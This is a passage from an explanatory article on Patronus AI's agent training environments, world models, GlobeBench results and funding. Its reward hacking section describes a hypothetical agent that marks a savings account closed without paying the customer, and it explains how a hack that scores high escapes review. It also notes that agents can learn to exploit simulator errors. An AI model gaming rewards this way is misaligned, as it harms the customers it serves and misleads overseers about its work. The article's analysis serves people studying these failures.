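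Qian told VentureBeat that "benchmarks have become environments". Patronus AI's *Introducing Generative Simulators* says that training teams at all the major labs now use FinanceBench, for example, as an environment. If so, a high FinanceBench score from one of those labs' models may reflect practice on the test, the contamination problem that Qian had promised in 2023 to avoid.

There is little public evidence that the simulators work. Patronus AI's paper, which the company calls a position and a preview, reports no experiments. The company told VentureBeat that training in its environments had raised task completion by 10% to 20% in areas such as software engineering and customer service. It is unclear whether these are percentage points, and the company gave no comparison with training in a fixed environment. Its claim of demand for the environments is more credible. Kannappan said revenue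 had grown fifteenfold in 2025, largely because of them, although he gave no amounts.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Suppose the scoring rule for the savings account checks only whether the database lists the account as closed. An agent could change that entry without paying the customer. Training would then reinforce this behavior, because it earns the same reward as doing the task properly.

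Qian told VentureBeat that reward hacking is "fundamentally a problem when systems are static", comparing it to students learning to cheat on a test. An agent learns a hack by meeting the same flaw many times. If the next task uses a different database and its scoring rule checks the payment, changing the entry earns no reward. Over enough varied tasks, doing the work properly should score higher than any single trick. The argument is good for hacks that depend on a memorised answer or a quirk of one environment.

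Variety is a much weaker safeguard when the environments share a flaw. In Patronus AI's procedure, the same language model writes all the scoring rules. If those rules often omit a check on payments, the agent will find the same gap in hundreds of different tasks. Variety could then make the problem worse, because the agent would learn a trick that works in almost all of them.

The published procedure could also miss such a trick, because the overseer reviews only low-scoring attempts and a successful hack scores high. The hack also raises the average reward, and the curriculum adjuster may respond by making the tasks harder. The company wants its scoring rules to be verifiable, meaning that a program can check the result, but a program can correctly check the database entry without detecting that the customer was not paid.

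A month after the launch, the founders acknowledged part of this problem. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) wrote in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* that reward functions generated without human supervision need "careful vetting". They also tested how well models could detect reward hacks in coding work. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged attempts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. A simulator produces many attempts to compare, which helps Qian's case, but a detector that scores 63% would still make many mistakes.

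None of this tests Qian's claim directly. Researchers could test it by training one copy of an agent in a fixed environment and another in a changing one, then having people check the high-scoring attempts of both for hacks. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to expect changing environments to make narrow tricks less effective, but not to rely on those environments to stop an agent from exploiting a recurring flaw.

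## Simulated digital workplaces and the Series B, 2026

Patronus AI's Generative Simulators of December 2025 gave agents imitation databases and payment systems to practice on. Six months later, the company unveiled what it calls a Digital World Model, which removes the need for much of the imitation software by predicting how software or other digital environments respond to an agent's action.

The usual way to let an agent practice on a booking system is to build a working copy with a real database and real code, so that when the agent changes a booking, a program changes a record. A Digital World Model instead reads the agent's request and writes the reply the booking system would probably have sent, without running any such code. Press coverage blurred this difference. For instance, SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026) described the simulations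 as "full working replicas of websites and corporate applications".

### One tool call, step by step

The example in Patronus AI's *AI World Models* is an airline's support agent helping a passenger move a flight from London to New York to 15 October. The developer first describes the surroundings in five parts:

| Part | In the flight example |
|---|---|
| Environment state | The booking, and two possible flights with their fares and free seats |
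| Task context | The passenger wants to see the options for a change |
| Tool descriptions | What the flight-search tool needs, and the format of its reply |
| Domain rules | A change costs £70 plus any rise in fare and tax; full flights don't qualify |
| Steering directives | Write only the tool's reply, and don't invent flights or prices |

The agent then calls the flight-search tool with the booking reference and the new date. The model leaves out one flight, which is full, and returns the other at a price of £145:

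$$70 + (575 - 510) + (136 - 126) = 145$$

The agent treats this reply as if the airline had sent it, and might then quote £145 to the passenger. If the passenger agrees, the agent calls a booking tool. The model predicts that tool's reply too, and the prediction must be consistent with the £145 already in the history.

When Patronus AI switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the model gave a total of £181, although the charges it listed still added up to £145. An agent that trusts the total will quote the wrong price. If the scoring rule uses £145 as the right answer, training penalizes the agent for reading the tool's reply correctly. If the rule uses the simulation's total, training rewards the error. A later reply might also go back to £145, and the agent would then be training on inconsistent prices.

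Working copies have bugs too, but an engineer can find the faulty line and fix it. An ordinary program could have calculated this price exactly, because the developer had already typed in the fares and the rules. Prediction is more useful when the rules are hard to write down, or when a developer wants hundreds of different workplaces and can't build each one. Developers can also instruct the model to make a tool fail, to see whether the agent recovers.

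### Filling in the blanks

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (July 2026) compared two ways of generating such replies. Its sole author, Deshpande, is a Patronus AI researcher who also worked on TRAIL.

Most language models write from left to right, and each token can depend only on the ones before it. The flight reply's format puts the total before its breakdown, so such a model has to commit to a total before writing the parts. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in an order that can vary. In principle, it could write the £70, £65 and £10 first and the total afterwards.

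To train such a model, a developer takes a real reply, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability $\tau$. The model learns to restore the hidden tokens by minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k\ \text{hidden}}\log p(x_k \mid \text{visible tokens},\ \text{history})\right]$$

Here $p(x_k \mid \ldots)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token $x_k$. Dividing by $\tau$ stops replies with more hidden tokens from dominating training. Because the hidden tokens differ each time, the model learns to work out a total from its parts and a missing part from the total.

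These models look ahead less than this suggests. SDAR-8B, the diffusion model that Deshpande used to train agents, normally fills in text in blocks of four tokens and can use later tokens only within the current block. A total and its breakdown are usually more than four tokens apart. A version with blocks of 32 tokens gave the idea some support. When the number of correct later tokens supplied in advance increased from one to sixteen, its accuracy on 250 cases rose from 90% to 94%, while a left-to-right model stayed at 86%. But Deshpande concedes that attention in both directions does not by itself explain the diffusion models' better results. Patronus AI describes its commercial model as a diffusion model, and that model still produced the mismatched £181.

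### Practice in unfamiliar environments

Deshpande trained the world models on 239,403 recorded agent runs from nine environments. Agents then practiced against two of them: SDAR-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B, a left-to-right model with 27 billion. The practice took place in simulations of three environments that were missing from the recordings. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, ScienceWorld of simple science experiments, and AppWorld of imitation apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The agents were three small models, LFM2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral, and they took their final tests in the real environments. The paper highlights these gains:

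| Agent and environment | Before training | After practice with SDAR-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 in ALFWorld | 5.7% | 53.6% | 47.9 |
| Mistral in ScienceWorld | 3.3% | 48.4% | 45.1 |
| Mistral in ALFWorld | 1.7% | 34.3% | 32.6 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 47%" comes from the first row, which uses an agent with no training for the task as the baseline. The gain probably includes the effect of demonstrations, since Deshpande also trained agents on completed tasks from the real environments, about 1,000 of them for ALFWorld. The comparison between the two simulators is more informative. Agents that practiced with SDAR-8B did better than those that practiced with the other simulator in all nine combinations of agent and environment, by 5.3 points on average. Deshpande does not discuss how agents would have done with the same practice in the real environments, which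 would show how much they lose by practicing in simulation.

SDAR-8B's advantage may come partly from greater variety in the rewards agents earned. The agents learned by comparing eight attempts at the same task, so they learned nothing when all eight earned the same reward. This happened in 34.6% of cases with SDAR-8B and 47.3% with Qwen3.5-27B.

The AppWorld experiment needed a good deal of code, although Patronus AI's *Preview of the First Digital World Model* advertises "No gym code needed" (a gym is a practice environment). Ordinary software checked whether each call was valid, selected the matching records and answered the calls that changed data. The world model mainly formatted the selected records, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model can replace the software.

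Researchers outside the company have also found that text-based world models can help agents. In *From Word to World*, for example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a 15% gain in ScienceWorld. They add that the benefits depend on how complex the environment is and how much of the agents' behavior the training data cover.

Deshpande also lists recurring failures. When an agent requested the second page of a list of songs, the world model sent the first page again, so the agent counted those songs twice. In ScienceWorld, an agent picked up the same thermometer three times, and the model confirmed it each time. Other faults included altered access keys and error messages that were repeated on every later attempt. SDAR-8B referred to nonexistent things in 3.9% of turns, less than half Qwen3.5-27B's rate, but it repeated pages more often.

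Such errors accumulate. SDAR-8B's replies passed automatic consistency checks 96.8% of the time in the first five turns and 91.7% of the time after turn 25. Even at the higher rate, and if errors were independent, the chance of at least one failed check in 20 turns would be

$$1 - 0.968^{20} \approx 48\%$$

Kannappan wants environments where an agent can work for ten hours, ten days or even ten weeks, according to The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026). Simulations that long would need far lower error rates, or regular checks against real software.

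### The preview chart and GlobeBench

A chart in Patronus AI's *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World's Intelligence* compares the Digital World Model with two frontier models in five kinds of work. The company's model scored highest in coding, dialogue, research and general tool use, but lowest on graphical interfaces, where an agent works with windows and buttons. The accompanying text does not name the other two models or explain what the scores measure, so the size of each lead is hard to interpret.

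The choice of tests may also have helped. The company names the public benchmarks behind the four domains it led. The dialogue benchmarks, where its lead was largest, also supplied training recordings for Deshpande's paper, and the research benchmarks apparently did too. If the commercial model learned from the same recordings, it was tested on systems it had already encountered in training.

In October 2026, four Patronus AI researchers published *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test in which a model predicts the reply to an agent's action. Each of the 1,632 tasks contains a record of the agent's earlier actions, the replies it received and one final action. The team got the correct reply by running the final action in software, and a model fails the task if it gets a single value wrong. For 955 of the tasks, that software was a simulator following rules the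 team had written.

| Model | Kind | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | General | 49.6% |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | General | 28.1% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (Alibaba's Qwen team) | World model | 14.5% |
| Digital World Model (Patronus AI) | World model | 5.2% |
| Laguna S2.1 (Poolside) | General | 2.5% |

Patronus AI's own model came 19th of 20 and did worse than the median general model on each of the 19 skills in the test. Claude Fable 5, one place above it, scored low largely because Anthropic's safety filters blocked 80% of the tasks.

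GlobeBench tested the Digital World Model under unfavorable conditions. The models received only the history and the final action, without the five-part description that the product normally receives. Many histories were also very long. Half the prompts exceeded about 26,800 tokens, while Deshpande's world models were trained on sequences of at most 16,384. But length only partly explains the Digital World Model's low score. On the 408 tasks whose answer depended on something from the last 40 turns, it passed 12%, compared with an average of 42% for all 20 models.

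The June chart and the October result may both be accurate if they measured different things. In the July paper, Deshpande scored replies mainly by how closely they resembled real ones, arguing that a tool can give more than one valid answer. Four experts also rated the correctness of SDAR-8B's replies at an average of 4.25 out of 5, but their scale gave a 4 to replies with minor factual errors. A correctly formatted reply with a price of £181 could score well on these measures but would fail GlobeBench. GlobeBench's stricter standard is the right one when an agent's reward depends on the price.

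General models do not meet that standard reliably either. There were 631 tasks that no model solved, and each task covers only one step, so the scores do not measure how errors build up. Saban and colleagues warn that training will teach an agent to exploit a simulator's mistakes if it can. This is the same reward hacking problem, except that the flaw may be in the simulated software as well as in the scoring rule.

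### The Series B and the market

Patronus AI announced its $50 million Series B on 25 June 2026, the same day it unveiled the Digital World Model. Greenfield Partners, a venture capital firm, led the round. Samsung and the earlier investors Lightspeed, Notable Capital and Datadog also took part. The round brought the company's total funding to $70 million.

Patronus AI said in its press release that revenue had grown more than fifteenfold in a year, but gave no amounts. That could mean growth from $200,000 to $3 million or from $2 million to $30 million. Kannappan had already reported fifteenfold growth for 2025, so the two claims may largely describe the same increase. The growth came before the Digital World Model's release, so it is evidence of demand for practice environments in general.

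Patronus AI says it works with most of the leading frontier labs and hyperscalers (the largest cloud computing companies). Glenn Solomon of Notable Capital, which owns part of Patronus AI, told reporters that virtually every frontier lab was a customer. Neither statement included a list of customers.

SiliconANGLE saw few obvious rivals to Patronus AI, while The Next Web called the market crowded. Start-ups such as Deeptune and Plato also build practice environments for agents, and Mercor and Surge supply labs with training material from human experts. Kannappan considers the labs' own evaluation teams the main competition. Labs can also use Qwen-AgentWorld, an openly published world model that covers seven kinds of agent work. It passed nearly three times as many GlobeBench tasks as Patronus AI's model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed more than nine times as many. By this measure OpenAI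 already owns a much better simulator, though a large model would probably cost more to run for millions of replies. To keep labs as customers, Patronus AI has to offer something they can't easily make themselves, such as well-designed tasks and scoring rules.

### From grader to supplier

In 2023, the founders offered businesses independent evaluations of other companies' models. Patronus AI now sells training material to the makers of those models, so the early comparison with Moody's no longer fits well.

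The change gives the company a reason to go easy on its customers. There are only a few frontier labs, so losing one over a harsh public ranking could cost far more than losing one of many banks. Bias could also arise unintentionally. A model trained in Patronus AI's environments learns what the company's staff reward as good work, so it may have an advantage over models trained elsewhere if the same staff then write a benchmark. Bansal and Maini's simulation of companies that both sell data and rank models illustrated this risk.

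Patronus AI says that training and evaluation are merging. "Benchmarks were never the destination," Kannappan said in the company's press release, arguing that a fixed test does not show whether an agent can recover from failure during long, unpredictable work. Solomon and Cahana (2026) add in *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do* that improving a model benefits every product built on it. Writing for the lead investor, Inbar and Levine (2026) argue in *Simulating the Digital World* that experience in evaluation is valuable because one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning is judging results without rewarding shortcuts.

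They are right that the technology overlaps, since a benchmark for agents and a training environment both need tasks, surroundings and a scoring rule. The difference is whether the developer uses the score to compare models or to change one. But this shows only that the two jobs need the same skills, not that one company should do both. An accountant who keeps a company's books could also audit them, but investors still want someone else to do it. The merger also increases the need for outside tests, because training a model in an environment contaminates its score there.

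GlobeBench is a useful test of whether the company can do both. OpenAI, which Patronus AI lists as a customer, made the top-ranked model, and another OpenAI model judged the replies that fixed rules could not settle. The risk of favoritism is lower than it looks, because the correct answers came from running programs, not from a language model, and the judge did not see which model had written each reply. Saban and colleagues also released the tasks, the replies and the judge's decisions, so anyone can redo the scoring. They also published a poor result for their employer's newest product. This is good evidence that the company's researchers can report unwelcome findings in public. It is weaker evidence about private evaluations, where outsiders see neither the tests nor the contracts.

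The company's public news since June has mostly been research. Patronus AI lists the masked diffusion paper at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and GlobeBench at one of its workshops. Its front page, which features GlobeBench and so dates from October 2026 or later, now opens with the slogan "Behavioral alignment is the next frontier of AI". The company argues that agents know enough to do the work but lack the judgment that people learn on the job and often don't write down, such as when to object to an instruction or how to decide when sources disagree. Evaluation is now the first step in a training service, in which Patronus AI says it builds worlds with scattered information and conflicting requests, studies why agents cut corners there, and then makes training data to correct that behavior.

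Judgment is much harder to grade than the price of a flight. In June, the simulated worlds covered software engineering and finance, where a program can often check the result, and Kannappan acknowledged that many other areas were "very non-verifiable or very hard to verify". If two competent people disagree about whether an agent should have objected to an instruction, whoever writes the scoring rule has to choose one view. A lab that trains on the resulting data adopts that view, which outsiders cannot check by running software as they can with GlobeBench.
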